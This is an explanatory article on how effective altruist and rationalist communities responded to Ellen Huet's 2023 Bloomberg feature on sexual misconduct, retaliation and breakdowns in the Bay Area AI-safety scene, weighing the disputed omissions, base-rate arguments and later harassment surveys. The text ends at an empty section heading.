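# How effective altruists and rationalists responded to Ellen Huet's 2023 Bloomberg feature

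## What the feature reported and what came just before it

On 7 March 2023 Bloomberg Businessweek published a feature by Ellen Huet, a reporter who covers Silicon Valley, about people in the San Francisco Bay Area who fear that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Huet described a close-knit scene in which women alleged sexual harassment and assault, several people had psychotic breakdowns, and women who complained lost friends and work. Many of the allegations remain untested. The feature dealt with three overlapping groups (effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers), and members of all three argued about it at length on their forums. They disagreed about whether Huet had the facts right and which of the groups those facts concerned.

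### The communities and their institutions

Effective altruism (EA), which took its name in 2011, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members use this approach to choose charities, careers and research to fund. Their usual causes are global health, farmed animals and threats to humanity's survival. Those who prioritize the far future, and therefore mostly those threats, call themselves longtermists.

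The rationalist community grew up around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who launched the forum LessWrong in 2009. Rationalists study the biases in human thinking and try to correct their own. Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that a hostile AI could destroy humanity within decades. His argument led many rationalists to take an interest in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent this, when it had little money or standing. Many people are both rationalists and effective altruists, though others belong to one movement and object to being taken for members of the other.

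The main public discussion site for rationalists is LessWrong, and for effective altruists it is the EA Forum. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded in Oxford in 2012, runs the EA Forum and the main EA conferences. CEA's legal parent in 2023 was Effective Ventures (EV), which had a British and an American board. CEA's Community Health team takes reports of misconduct and can advise people or bar them from CEA events, but it can't expel anyone from effective altruism because the movement has no membership list.

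The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) are rationalist organisations in Berkeley, and neither is part of CEA. Yudkowsky created MIRI, which does research on AI safety. CFAR began as an offshoot of MIRI and runs workshops on clear thinking.

These groups are formally separate, but in the Bay Area their members often worked together, invested in one another's companies, shared houses and dated each other, some of them polyamorously (with several partners who all know of the arrangement). Their funding overlapped too. By Huet's account, Open Philanthropy, an EA funder that draws on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, raised its grants for longtermist causes from $2 million in 2015 to more than $100 million in 2021. In 2019 it gave MIRI $7.7 million. A researcher could work at a rationalist institute on an EA grant,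 which makes it hard to say whether a problem was an EA one or a rationalist one.

### FTX and the TIME article

The feature followed the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was the movement's most famous follower and one of its largest donors. He had gathered a group of leading effective altruists to run the Future Fund, which was to spend $100 million a year on longtermist causes. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud. Carmichael (2023), in *Questioning the analytical methods of Effective Altruism*, wrote that the bankruptcy and the charges intensified existing criticisms of EA. Inside the movement, people felt something closer to betrayal. Julia Wise, who had spent years handling complaints at CEA, told the New Statesman (2023) that she had felt "horrified and disappointed" to see one reckless person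 undo other people's good work.

In February 2023, TIME magazine published a report on sexual harassment and abuse in effective altruism. Its reporter had interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. They held EA itself partly responsible, citing its mostly male membership, the mixing of jobs and relationships, polyamory, and the overlap with rationalist groups. Most of the alleged abuse had happened in the Bay Area, though the women also described incidents in three other states and abroad. Many asked for anonymity because a small number of people and organisations controlled the good jobs.

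The TIME article described at length a shared house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021 a woman accused the man who helped run the house of sexual misconduct. He denied this and a second complaint, from the woman who ran the house with him. The residents discussed the matter in a shared document. One of them estimated that between 1 and 10 per cent of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and that this implied a probability "between 27% and 96%" of living with someone who had done something horrible. The figures fit a calculation for about 31 other people, each treated as an independent draw, since 1 − 0.99³¹ is roughly 0.27 and 1 − 0.9³¹ is roughly 0.96. The arithmetic is correct but has no bearing on whether this man had done what the two women said he had. The article presented it as an example of residents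 applying mathematics to a painful accusation.

Responding for CEA in the same article, Wise told TIME that she had handled roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She acknowledged that people had been treated badly, but doubted that the movement was the cause and asked how anyone could separate "a community problem" from "a Bay Area problem". She also described how her team tried to balance the possible harm to an accused person if a report was wrong against the possible harm to everyone else if it was right. In August 2022 she had written that private restrictions seemed to her to avoid the worst of both. But when restrictions are private, outsiders can't see whether anyone acted, and this problem came up again as soon as the feature appeared.

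People in the movement were anxious during the month between the TIME article and the Bloomberg feature. A volunteer organiser in Denmark, who was due to run a workshop for gifted high-school students that April, asked publicly whether to warn the hosts about the TIME article so they could reconsider. Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned from the EV board, and CEA was planning a project on women's experiences in the movement. Most people who read the feature on 7 March were already in the middle of an argument.

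### What the feature alleged

Huet had interviewed eight women "at all levels of the community", meaning the shared subculture of rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Typically, the ideas drew them in, and then their social lives came to revolve around the community, with parties at group houses and chat groups of hundreds of people. They described pervasive casual misogyny. Relationships between young women and much older men were common, as was polyamory. Huet wrote that neither is harmful in itself, but several of the women said that influential older men used both norms to get more partners.

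Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, an AI researcher at Google Brain, said that men who already had partners propositioned her at EA meetups and lectured her on how outdated monogamy was. She had written about this on the EA Forum, where readers heavily downvoted the post, and she eventually removed it. Sonia Joseph, who had moved to the Bay Area for a career in AI, recalled one rationalist man introducing her to another as "perfect ratbait". She said that when she was 22, acquaintances encouraged her to have dinner with a startup founder of about 40. According to Joseph, he defended sexual relationships between grown men and young girls, followed her home and insisted on staying the night. She said that he slept on the living-room floor and that she felt unsafe until he left.

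Five of the women alleged that they had experienced sexual assault or misconduct themselves. Joseph, one of the five, said that an AI researcher she later dated had committed sexual misconduct, and she filed a report with the San Francisco police. Angela Pang, who had found the rationalists through posts on Quora, said that someone in the community assaulted her, admitted wrongdoing, and later denied it. Others gave their accounts anonymously.

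The feature gave as much weight to what happened after women complained as to the alleged misconduct itself. Joseph said that her allegations split the community and that people questioned her mental health to discredit her. She moved to Canada. Rochelle Shen, a startup founder who used to run a group house, said that a woman mediating a misconduct allegation kept asking her to think of the man's career and of "the consequences for the community". Another woman, who asked Huet not to identify her, said that a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her and that after she confronted him she lost job offers, speaking engagements and invitations to AI events. She said that people told her allegations of misconduct held back AI safety, and that one person suggested suicide.

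The feature also covered mental breakdowns. Jessica Taylor's job at MIRI sometimes involved imagining AI systems that torture people. In 2017 she spent three weeks in hospital with delusions that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world. Taylor had already described all this in a LessWrong post, where she acknowledged taking psychedelics but also blamed a workplace where nightmare scenarios and ordinary life had blurred together. Huet reported that several people around Taylor had similar episodes, and that one of them died by suicide in 2018 and another in 2021.

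Huet described these episodes as part of a culture in which people called outsiders "NPCs" (non-player characters, the background figures in a video game) and "debugged" one another at parties through confrontational questioning. Some took psychedelics hoping to become more "agentic", meaning more able to act on the world. Qiaochu Yuan, a former rationalist who had dropped out of a mathematics doctorate after coming to believe that AI might end humanity within 20 years, told Huet that people will do "all sorts of crazy stuff" once they think it will help prevent the end of the world. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of CEA, said that others deferred when high-status people called AI risk vital, and that she had never been clear how anyone could tell whether their work was making AI safer.

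The feature ends with the paper clip maximizer, a thought experiment about a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paper clips and which turns everything it can reach into them. AI safety researchers use it to explain how a harmless-sounding goal can end in disaster. Huet applied it to the researchers themselves, writing, "Few seem to grasp the ways this subculture is mimicking that tunnel vision." In her version, the single goal is saving the world, and women and mentally fragile people are harmed in its pursuit. She predicted that as AI grows more powerful, the stakes will feel even higher to the people obsessed with controlling it, and that the damage already done won't matter to them.

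### What Huet reported and what she inferred

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Some claims rest on writing that predates Huet's reporting, including posts by Taylor and Gopalakrishnan and a summary, which Huet quoted, that a CFAR committee circulated in 2018 about a man facing allegations of abuse. Readers can be fairly confident about who wrote these documents, though a post by someone recovering from psychosis is weaker evidence about what caused the psychosis. The named women staked their reputations on their accounts, and other people in a small scene could confirm or contradict them. The anonymous accounts are much harder for readers to check. They include the most serious claim of professional retaliation, though a source who had faced such retaliation would be expected to want anonymity.

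The feature drew two broader conclusions from this material, one of them about frequency. Huet wrote that sexual harassment and abuse were "distressingly common" in the subculture, "according to interviews with eight women". Eight interviews can show that abuse happened more than once and that several women thought it widespread, but they can't establish a rate, because nobody knows how many women the eight represent. The feature also made no comparison with other workplaces or social scenes. On the EA Forum, a pseudonymous commenter, fenneko, asked how Huet had chosen the eight women and whether any of them had disagreed.

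Huet's other conclusion was that a way of thinking which prizes extremes (the most truth, the most good, the most important reason) can "provide cover for destructive or despicable behavior". The interviews support this conclusion better. If the anonymous woman's account is accurate, people around her named AI safety as a reason to keep quiet, which is a clear case of the ideology serving as cover. Shen's mediator is a less clear case, because universities and churches have also asked accusers to think of a man's career and the good of the institution, without any theory about AI. The feature's evidence doesn't establish whether the ideology made abuse more likely in the first place or only supplied a local excuse for it. Nor does it establish whether the ideology contributed to the breakdowns. Taylor drew a link between her work and her psychosis, and Huet extended it to people who hadn't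 necessarily drawn it for themselves.

### Two headlines and three shared witnesses

The feature circulated under more than one headline. The best known, "The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession", doesn't name a movement. Its web address contains the words "effective altruism's problems go beyond Sam Bankman-Fried", probably left over from another title. Anyone who saw only the link, four months after FTX collapsed, would have taken it for a story about EA. Much of the text is about rationalists, MIRI and CFAR, so effective altruists who later complained that Huet had blamed the wrong group could point to the mismatch between the link and the text.

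The feature's overlap with the TIME article caused further confusion, because many readers responded to both at once. Joseph, Gopalakrishnan and Shen appear by name in both. fenneko compared the two articles account by account and concluded that some of the allegations were the same ones told again. That is clearly right in Joseph's case. She had told TIME about a dinner in 2018, when she was 22, with a man nearly twice her age who made the same argument about older men and young girls, and her former roommate confirmed to the magazine that Joseph had spoken of it at the time. The seven women in one article and the eight in the other were therefore fewer than fifteen people in total, and the two national publications' reports, which appeared within five weeks of each other, were not wholly independent. But the feature also included Pang's account, Taylor's account and the CFAR material, none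 of which had appeared in the TIME article.

The two publications also labelled the same people differently. TIME described the man at Joseph's dinner as "connected to EA", while the feature called him a founder "in the rationalist sphere". Shen had run an "EA-adjacent" event space according to TIME, and a "rationalist-adjacent" group house according to the feature.

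## The dispute over accuracy and omissions, March 2023

On the day the feature appeared, an anonymous user posted long extracts from it on LessWrong and added, "I expect this forum to respond with minimization and denial." The extracts soon appeared on the EA Forum too, in a thread called *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* (2023), which drew 139 comments. At one point, LessWrong readers had downvoted the post on their site to a score of zero, which the pseudonymous commenter titotal called "completely unwarranted". Another commenter defended the downvotes, saying that the article was poor and contained nothing new to LessWrong users.

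A female AI researcher wrote on LessWrong that she had experienced abuse in these communities, found the replies horrifying to read, and no longer wanted to visit the site. Another commenter thought it "appropriate to minimize things which are in fact minimal", since the community had already argued out most of these cases. The main defence on both forums was the partly checkable claim that the cases were old, that somebody had dealt with them, and that Huet had left that out.

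### The man at the dinner

On LessWrong, ChristianKl wrote that two of the feature's stories seemed to be about the same man, and that several rationalist spaces had already banned him. Huet hadn't mentioned the bans. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, thought it very likely that the stories were about the same man. fenneko explained the reasoning on the EA Forum. One story was about Sonia Joseph's dinner with the startup founder, and the other was about a condescending sexual remark that a "prominent rationalist" had made to a writer on the edge of the scene. fenneko believed the man at the dinner could be identified because a line in the TIME article connected him to another woman's allegation. According to fenneko, EA events had excluded this man for many years, and meetups for readers of Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, had excluded him for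 at least a few years.

Someone who, by their own description, wasn't active in the Bay Area scene inferred all this from published articles. If the inference was right, the omission was real, because the feature gave readers no reason to think that anyone had ever excluded this man.

A Bay Area commenter found the feature so misleading that it was hard not to see this as deliberate, and others said Huet had hidden the bans because they undermined her story. They had no evidence about her motives. A more ordinary explanation is that listing the bans would have helped readers identify a man the feature kept anonymous. The feature could still have said, without naming anyone, that some groups had excluded him.

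titotal replied that the bans had been less effective than their defenders implied. In 2020 the man was invited to speak at an unofficial online meetup for Slate Star Codex readers. Alexander had no part in it and kept his own ban in place, but the organiser announced the talk on LessWrong, nobody objected, and it went ahead. titotal also pointed to Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, who had since argued for letting the man back into meetups.

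In a comment that another user reposted on the EA Forum, Salamon apologised for her part in ostracising him. She had come to believe that people shut him out partly because he criticised rationalist and EA institutions, although nobody had said so at the time. She conceded that he yelled more than she would like. She now thought that communities should protect their members by giving them more information and should stop telling them whom to avoid. This is a serious argument about free discussion, but it fits allegations of sexual misconduct poorly, because the worry there is what a man might do to someone he meets at an event.

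Commenters on the EA Forum then argued over how public the bans had been. One said they hadn't been quiet, but that the 2020 organiser lived in Israel and there was no process for telling people who run such meetups about bans in California. Another had searched and found very little in public, only a post objecting to one of the bans and a list on which Alexander had given just a first name and an initial. If someone running a meetup could miss the bans, the bans can't have done much to protect newcomers. The 2020 organiser later published an apology.

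A further exchange did more to weaken the "already handled" defence. An anonymous commenter alleged that the man was still giving out grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which finances work on humanity's long-term prospects. Habryka, who was closely involved in running the fund, guessed that the commenter had made this up. In under a minute, someone else found an archived web page listing the man as one of the fund's grantors in February 2022. Habryka apologised. He had forgotten about a programme that let a fairly large number of people each make small grants on their own authority. The man had started with a budget of $200,000, which Habryka thought reasonable. After checking the records, Habryka was confident that the man had since left the programme. He also argued that the fund wasn't really "EA funding", since many of the people who recommend its grants have little connection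 to the movement.

The original allegation was out of date, but only by about a year. Event organisers had been turning the man away while a fund close to both communities trusted him with money. ChristianKl was right that several groups had banned him but, as titotal correctly said, this was far from the whole community keeping its distance.

### Which cases had anyone handled?

fenneko went through most of the feature's accounts in turn, asking of each what anyone had done or could have done. The table combines those answers with what other commenters added.

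| Account in the feature | Sanction that commenters could point to |
|---|---|
| Joseph's dinner with a startup founder | Bans from EA events and Slate Star Codex meetups, if fenneko identified the man correctly |
| Condescending remark to a writer | The same bans, on the same condition |
| AI researcher whom Joseph later dated | None known; Joseph had gone to the police |
| Man accused by two former partners in 2018 | Bans from CFAR events, LessWrong and at least one group house |
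| Man who Angela Pang said assaulted her | None known until Pang herself reported a ban |
| Allegation discussed by Rochelle Shen and a mediator | None known |
| Prominent AI researcher accused by an anonymous woman | None known |

Before Pang wrote, commenters could match the feature's accounts to sanctions against two men. When discussing the researcher whom Joseph dated, fenneko had "no idea what this refers to" and wanted to know whether Joseph had given anyone the researcher's name and whether he had an employer who knew. In Shen's case, fenneko guessed that the mediator was a volunteer who wasn't acting for any organisation, but that doesn't establish what happened to the accused man.

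fenneko's list had no entry at all for the anonymous woman who said she lost work after confronting a prominent AI researcher. Other commenters did respond to her account. One wrote that anyone in AI safety who commits sexual assault is harming the field and should leave it, and that whoever suggested suicide to the woman should go too. Another argued that a person willing to prey on colleagues can't be very serious about doing good, however talented they are. Both comments reject the idea that protecting such a man protects the work. Neither could say who he was or whether he still had his job.

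Even for the dinner, the match is incomplete. One commenter inferred from CEA's statement on the TIME article that the man had probably been banned from its events for five years, which would put the ban in about 2018, the year of the dinner. But the commenters who cited his bans didn't show that any ban was a response to what Joseph described, or that the people who imposed the bans had heard about it. TIME's version also didn't include her claim that he followed her home and insisted on staying. The LessWrong commenter who had called the cases minimal made an exception for this detail, saying it was potentially important and someone should look into it.

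The cases that readers could identify had probably gone better than the ones they couldn't. One EA Forum commenter pointed out that women whose communities had turned against the accused man could safely let Huet print identifying details, while women who had met with criticism or retaliation had good reason to withhold them. Another commenter replied that some women might have stayed anonymous for other reasons, such as never having reported anything within the community. That's true, but no one in the community could have handled a complaint that was never made to them.

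The complaint about the age of the incidents is stronger. Among the misconduct accounts in the forum extracts, only the 2018 case has a year, so readers couldn't tell how long ago the others had happened. One commenter sensibly suggested giving the accused person's standing in the community both at the time of the incident and at the time of publication, which the feature did in one case.

### The CFAR case

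The exception was a man who volunteered and worked for CFAR and whom two people accused in 2018. Both had been in relationships with him when they were 19 and he was about twice their age. They told Huet that he used drugs and emotional manipulation to push them into extreme sadomasochistic scenarios far beyond what they were comfortable with. When these allegations emerged, a CFAR committee circulated a summary of CFAR's investigation into earlier claims against him. The summary largely cleared him and said he "should be seen as an ally". He didn't respond to Huet's requests for comment.

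Some commenters cited this man's case as an example of what Huet had left out. The Bay Area resident wrote that the man was banned from their group house, and that the feature read as though the various wrongdoers had faced no repercussions. But Huet had reported that, after an outcry, CFAR apologised for its "terribly inadequate" response, disbanded the committee and banned him from its events. This passage was among the extracts at the top of the EA Forum thread where commenters complained that the information was missing.

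LessWrong later imposed its own ban, which the feature didn't mention. Vaniver, the moderator responsible, brought it up in reply to the prediction of "minimization and denial". Vaniver wrote that the LessWrong extracts contained allegations against only one named man, and that the community had taken them seriously at the time. The LessWrong ban was for a related pattern of argument and misbehaviour, not directly for the allegations. Vaniver thought a website should be willing to publish people whom nobody would want at a party, because readers are in much less danger than guests, and that organisers of in-person events were better placed to judge such cases. Vaniver was relying on the extracts and had chosen not to click through to the article.

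Commenters agreed on the facts of the CFAR case but drew opposite lessons from it. fenneko called CFAR's first reaction very bad but remembered the rest of the community backing the accusers and driving the man out, which was "exactly what I'd hope for". A critic replied to a similar argument that many of the people who had shown bad judgement kept their positions. Both accounts can be true. The outcry succeeded, but CFAR's own procedure had just cleared the man, and the outcry depended on two people being willing to make their accusations widely known.

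### Angela Pang answers for herself

fenneko had written that it was "very unclear" what anyone could have done about Pang's case, and asked whether the man was still around. Pang then joined the thread and answered. She said that Julia Wise of CEA had handled her case "extremely respectfully". Wise had wanted to ban the man. Pang had hoped for more options than a ban, and felt there wasn't enough structural support to reach a solution that would have satisfied her. She understood that further reports had come in a few weeks earlier and that he was now banned.

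Pang considered most of EA quite respectful and said that CEA handles reports well, though this man was the only person she had ever reported to it. She had also seen sexual harassment at least once at an EA conference, but she didn't think anyone had reported it, because the woman called it out quickly and the man apologised. Her complaint was with rationalist culture and parts of the rationalist community "much, much more than CEA". She wrote that too little moderation there left "missing stairs" feeling empowered (people whom insiders know to be a hazard and quietly avoid, while newcomers get no warning). She would have reported everything far sooner if victims had had more options, or if she had known where EA ended and the rationalist and neighbouring communities began. She was discussing with Wise how to encourage earlier reports, and was preparing a joint statement with the man she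 had reported.

Pang's account is the best evidence in either thread of how CEA treated a complaint, because she made the complaint herself. It clears Wise of the indifference that a reader of the feature might have suspected, but it also shows how slowly a case could move even when the complainant trusted the person handling it. Pang didn't say whether Wise had held off because of Pang's own wishes or for another reason, but by her account the man was banned only after other people had reported him.

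### A disputed witness and the passage on psychosis

Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned the reliability of one of Huet's named sources, the writer who had reported the condescending remark. He said that, as he recalled, she had started a false story about his private life and kept repeating it to journalists after she should have known better. He suggested that readers disregard her allegations unless independent witnesses supported them. Yudkowsky would have known whether the story was true, but he also had an obvious interest in the answer, and he hedged on whether she had started it. Disregarding her allegations would remove little of what readers can check in the feature. Huet used the remark as an example of the milder misogyny that women described, and Joseph, Pang and Shen's accounts don't depend on it.

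People disagreed about whether the breakdowns should be attributed to the community. Huet had written that some people tried "jailbreaking" their minds. fenneko associated that word with a small breakaway group that had come to oppose both rationalists and effective altruists, and whose experiments took place while its members were leaving. On this reading, Huet had blamed the community for the conduct of a group hostile to it. Some organisations were hiring extra security in case members of the group turned up at events.

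A Bay Area resident claimed that, to their knowledge, no MIRI researcher had suffered a psychotic break in about a decade. Another commenter replied that the feature itself dated Jessica Taylor's break, which she partly blamed on her job at MIRI, to 2017. The commenter also quoted Taylor's allegation that at least two other former MIRI employees had experienced psychosis in recent years without much contact with the people usually blamed. Someone else thought it relevant that these were former employees, since MIRI was presumably no longer a large part of their lives.

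Alexander had investigated part of this before the feature came out, and commenters quoted his conclusion. He disagreed with many of Taylor's interpretations but generally accepted her facts about one social circle. He agreed with her that the circle's ideas and psychedelics may have contributed to her breakdown without being its only cause. He also said he knew nothing about the climate at MIRI. Taylor's own account therefore remains the main evidence about the workplace, much as it was when Huet reported on it.

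### Rationalists or effective altruists?

Many EA Forum users thought the feature had little to do with them. Ivy Mazzola, who had herself reported men in and around the community, wrote that its cases were years old and concerned rationalists far more than effective altruists. Above all, she wanted readers to remember that the two groups were different. One user asked the moderators to pin a notice saying so at the top of the thread, then softened the request. Another, who identified as a rationalist, said the EA Forum didn't need to defend rationalists because they could look after themselves.

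They had a point about the individual cases. CFAR and MIRI are rationalist organisations, and Pang mostly blamed rationalist culture. Even a commenter who found the stories horrifying thought most of the new allegations were closer to rationalism than to EA, and credited Huet with separating the two more carefully than TIME had.

The casual misogyny is harder to attribute to one community. A woman who had dealt with effective altruists but not rationalists replied to Mazzola that casual sexism within EA had demoralised her. She said she had not experienced sexual harassment, but the way Huet described men in the scene talking about women felt "very familiar". fenneko thanked her and said that comments like hers helped in deciding how much energy to put into these communities.

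The boundary between the two communities also mattered to anyone with a complaint. Pang took hers to CEA, although she thought the problem was mostly a rationalist one. She delayed reporting partly because she was unsure where one community ended and the other began. Another commenter, who was in touch with some of the women in the feature, also thought most of the toxicity came from the rationalist side, and wrote that it had "virtually no mechanisms of feedback". If that is right, telling a woman that her case belongs to the rationalists sends her away from the only team in the dispute whose job was to take her report.

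## The dispute over whether abuse was unusually common

Many commenters rejected Huet's claim that abuse was "distressingly common", even where they accepted the individual accounts. Their objection was about the base rate, or how common sexual misconduct is in comparable groups. Thousands of people had passed through the rationalist and EA communities over more than a decade. If 1 per cent of 5,000 people commit sexual misconduct at some point, there are 50 perpetrators, enough for several articles like Huet's even if the group were no worse than a university or a technology company.

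Commenters on both forums cited Scott Alexander's 2015 essay "Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers". China has more than a billion people, so even if only one in a thousand is a robber, a hostile writer has a million true stories to choose from. Readers who see enough of these stories will conclude that Chinese people are unusually prone to robbery, even though nobody has compared their robbery rate with anyone else's. Alexander did the same to cardiologists by listing real crimes that heart doctors had committed. His argument is sound, but it only shows that true stories can't establish that a group's rate is unusually high, and the rate may still be high.

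One LessWrong commenter accepted that there was no good evidence of above-average abuse among rationalists, but thought a higher rate somewhat likely because the community was mostly male. The commenter found it odd that people who tried to outdo the rest of society in so many ways had so little interest in finding out. Another user mocked this by applying the same reasoning to internet rumours that Democratic Party staff traffic children, and warned that any investigation would lend credibility to a smear. The comparison is poor because, as a third user replied, these accusations came from people who had joined the community for its ideals, and they described abuse that others had excused with the community's ideas.

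Oliver Habryka argued that the feature's thesis needed a comparison. He was right that claiming the subculture made abuse more likely requires some idea of how much abuse happens elsewhere. But another commenter replied that a failed response to a case matters whatever the rate of abuse. For example, CFAR's committee handled the 2018 allegations badly, regardless of how common abuse is in Berkeley.

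### The iceberg effect

On the EA Forum, Jason argued that the published cases were probably a small part of the total, which commenters called the iceberg effect. Few people report sexual assault to any authority. Some tell only a therapist or a trusted friend, so journalists will almost never find them, and newspapers can't afford to keep looking. A woman whom a reporter does find may not want to relive the experience. She may also fear that the man will recognise her, that she will damage EA's work, or that strangers on the EA Forum will dissect her story.

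Jason compared reports of abuse to arrests for drink-driving, where the police catch very few offenders. A first arrest might follow one bad decision, but a third almost certainly means that the driver does it often. Jason thought that the likely scale of abuse should rise in a similar way as more people come forward, but gave no estimate, partly because it was unclear how many of the stories involved the same men. That matters a great deal to the analogy, because the three arrests are of the same driver. Three complaints about one man would be similarly strong evidence of repeated abuse, but three complaints about three men in a community of thousands might be what the base rate predicts.

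Ivy Mazzola found it "a bit patronizing" to suggest that people who weren't alarmed by the feature had forgotten about uncounted victims. Daniel Glasscock replied that under-reporting affects the comparison groups too.

This reply works if people report the same share of incidents in both groups and researchers count those reports in the same way. The group with more reports per woman then does have more harassment. The reply fails when the shares differ. Suppose 10 in every 100 women in one group experience harassment and a tenth of them report it, while in another group 5 in every 100 do and a fifth of them report it. Both groups will show one report per 100 women, although the first has twice as much harassment. The reply also fails if one figure comes from women who approached a journalist and the other from an anonymous survey that asked everyone.

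Abuse could be reported either less or more often in these communities than elsewhere. Fear for their careers may have kept some women from reporting, and unclear boundaries between the communities delayed Angela Pang's report. But EA has a team that takes complaints and members who argue about misconduct in public, which many workplaces lack. Glasscock's reply does not affect Jason's more basic point that more women may need help than those in the articles.

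### The gender-ratio example

On LessWrong, pmk argued that women in a mostly male group could face more harassment even if its men were no worse than other men. In pmk's example, 1 per cent of men harass women. A group of 900 men and 100 women then has 9 harassers for 100 women, while an evenly split group of the same size has 5 for 500. The first group has nine times as many harassers per woman, and this ratio would be the same at any harassment rate shared by both groups. For women to be equally exposed in both, men in the first group would have to be one-ninth as likely to harass.

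The example assumes that each harasser targets as many women in the mostly male group as he would in the other, although he meets far fewer of them. If harassers instead mistreat a fixed share of the women they meet, a woman's risk depends on how often she meets men. Men are 90 per cent of the people she meets in the mostly male group and 50 per cent in the other, so her risk is 1.8 times as high in the first. The proportion of women in EA is also higher than 10 per cent. A later commenter on the EA Forum put it at 26 per cent, based on EA survey data. At that level, pmk's method gives a ratio of about 2.8, and the version based on meetings gives about 1.5.

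This undermines the assumption that if the men in a group are typical, women must be as safe there as elsewhere, though it doesn't establish how often men in these communities harass anyone. It also offers an explanation for any higher rate of harassment that doesn't involve polyamory or fear of AI, the causes the two magazines had emphasised.

### What women said about their own experience

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, wrote on LessWrong that she had never experienced anything "even remotely adjacent to sexual misconduct" in the community. She said this might be because she wasn't young, but thought it more likely that the feature was extremely biased. Mazzola said that she enjoyed the EA community, supported how it handled reports, and was tired of seeing women's positive accounts count for less than old and salacious ones. Others had the opposite experience, including the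 AI researcher who had suffered abuse in these communities and the woman who had been demoralised by casual sexism in EA.

A reply to Kosoy pointed out that abusers rarely mistreat everyone they meet. They pick vulnerable and isolated people and often take care to charm everyone else, so a woman can work beside an abuser for years and truthfully report no trouble. The accounts of women who described abuse don't show how common it was either, because commenters on a thread about abuse are self-selected and nobody knows how many women read it and wrote nothing. Both kinds of testimony are compatible with a community in which most women are fine and a minority are treated very badly, whether that minority is larger or smaller than elsewhere.

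### The charge of minimisation

The base-rate argument caused as much anger as anything in the feature. One EA Forum commenter called parts of fenneko's long analysis "incredibly trivializing". fenneko asked whether it would be trivialising to respond to an article about a murder epidemic in New York by pointing out that the city's murder rate is normal for the United States. The critic replied that EA was a community, not a city, and asked fenneko to imagine how a victim of sexual assault would feel on finding that the top comment amounted to "humans are gonna human". Another user added that people who want to command billions of dollars and shape a major industry should expect stricter scrutiny than others.

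Mazzola defended fenneko, who had also written that EA and the rationalists could do plenty of things better. She thought it was patronising to assume that women couldn't follow a nuanced argument and see the sympathy in it. David Kristoffersson called for compassion. A later commenter concluded from the replies that EA groups weren't safe to work for.

fenneko hadn't denied the accounts, and a false claim about frequency would do harm of its own. But the critics had a point about what the thread was like to read. A woman deciding whether to report someone could see strangers sorting other women's accounts into the serious and the negligible. If that discouraged her, the thread had made the iceberg problem worse, and any later comparison based on reports would make EA look better than it was.

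### An outside firm or EA researchers?

Jason and Mazzola both wanted better data but disagreed about who should collect it. CEA was already working on a project about the experiences of women and of trans and non-binary people, which Low, Oak and Grabowski (2023) had announced in a post on the EA Forum. Jason gave little weight to any organisation's report on itself when it had a reason to want good news, including reports by churches and sports leagues. After allegations of sexual misconduct in Antarctic research, the responsible agencies had hired an independent firm to run surveys and interviews. When one church in a group that Jason attended discovered a sexual predator, the group hired investigators, let people speak to them confidentially, and promised in advance to publish the report with only identifying details removed.

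Jason thought an outside firm could also fix some problems with the magazine articles. If women named the men in confidence, the firm could tell when several accounts concerned one man. It could also decide beforehand who counted as an effective altruist. Otherwise, a survey might inflate the rate by counting incidents involving anyone a respondent considered an EA, then dividing by a much narrower count of members.

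Mazzola didn't trust outsiders to write the survey questions because she thought that people unfamiliar with EA's workplaces, conferences, courses and parties would miss what goes wrong in them. She also wanted continuous monitoring, which would be hard to leave to a contractor forever. As a compromise, she preferred Rethink Priorities, an EA research organisation with a professional survey team that was separate from CEA's legal parent. She wrote that she would find it hard to imagine staying if effective altruists couldn't trust skilled colleagues to look for the truth.

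Jason replied that moving the work from CEA to Rethink Priorities would barely improve its credibility with outsiders, and that any competent firm would consult the community before writing a survey. An outside firm could at least hold the raw data, remove identifying details and audit the analysis. This hybrid meets Mazzola's objection about the questions and gives former members, who may trust no EA organisation, someone else to talk to. It can't satisfy her wish that EA's own researchers be trusted to do the job.

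### What the surveys measured

Alexander had asked about harassment in his 2018 survey of Slate Star Codex readers. Among 99 women who identified as effective altruists, 18 per cent said they had experienced sexual harassment at work at some point in their lives, against 20 per cent of 270 other women. Outside work, the figures were 57 and 61 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Alexander doubted that anyone could conclude much from them. With samples this small, the workplace figures are compatible with a true rate among EA women from about 11 points lower to 7 points higher than among the other women. The workplace question also covered every job a woman had ever held, and the comparison group was other readers of a blog popular with rationalists.

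In December 2023, Rethink Priorities published *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment*, which invited people to take an "EA Climate and Harassment Survey". CEA's Community Health team had requested the survey, which was due to close on 1 January 2024. It dealt mainly with sexual harassment and gender-related experiences, a subject on which nobody in the 2023 threads had figures. Nobody appears to have published the results.

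The surveys Rethink Priorities published measured satisfaction with the EA community rather than the rate of abuse. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) reported an average satisfaction of 7.31 out of 10 among men and 6.93 among everyone else. People who didn't identify as men were also slightly less likely to expect to stay involved for another three years. This survey predates the feature, so these differences can't be a reaction to it. In the 2024 survey, the satisfaction gap was almost the same, at 0.37 points.

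Between those two surveys, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers 2024) reported on 398 people who answered between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Of the 304 who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 3 per cent (about nine people) cited harassment scandals as very important, while 13 per cent cited FTX. A broader category covering diversity, racism and sexism came up in 38 per cent of the answers at some level of importance, more than any other category. Women who had left because of harassment would be unlikely to appear in any of these surveys.

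### The argument returns in 2026

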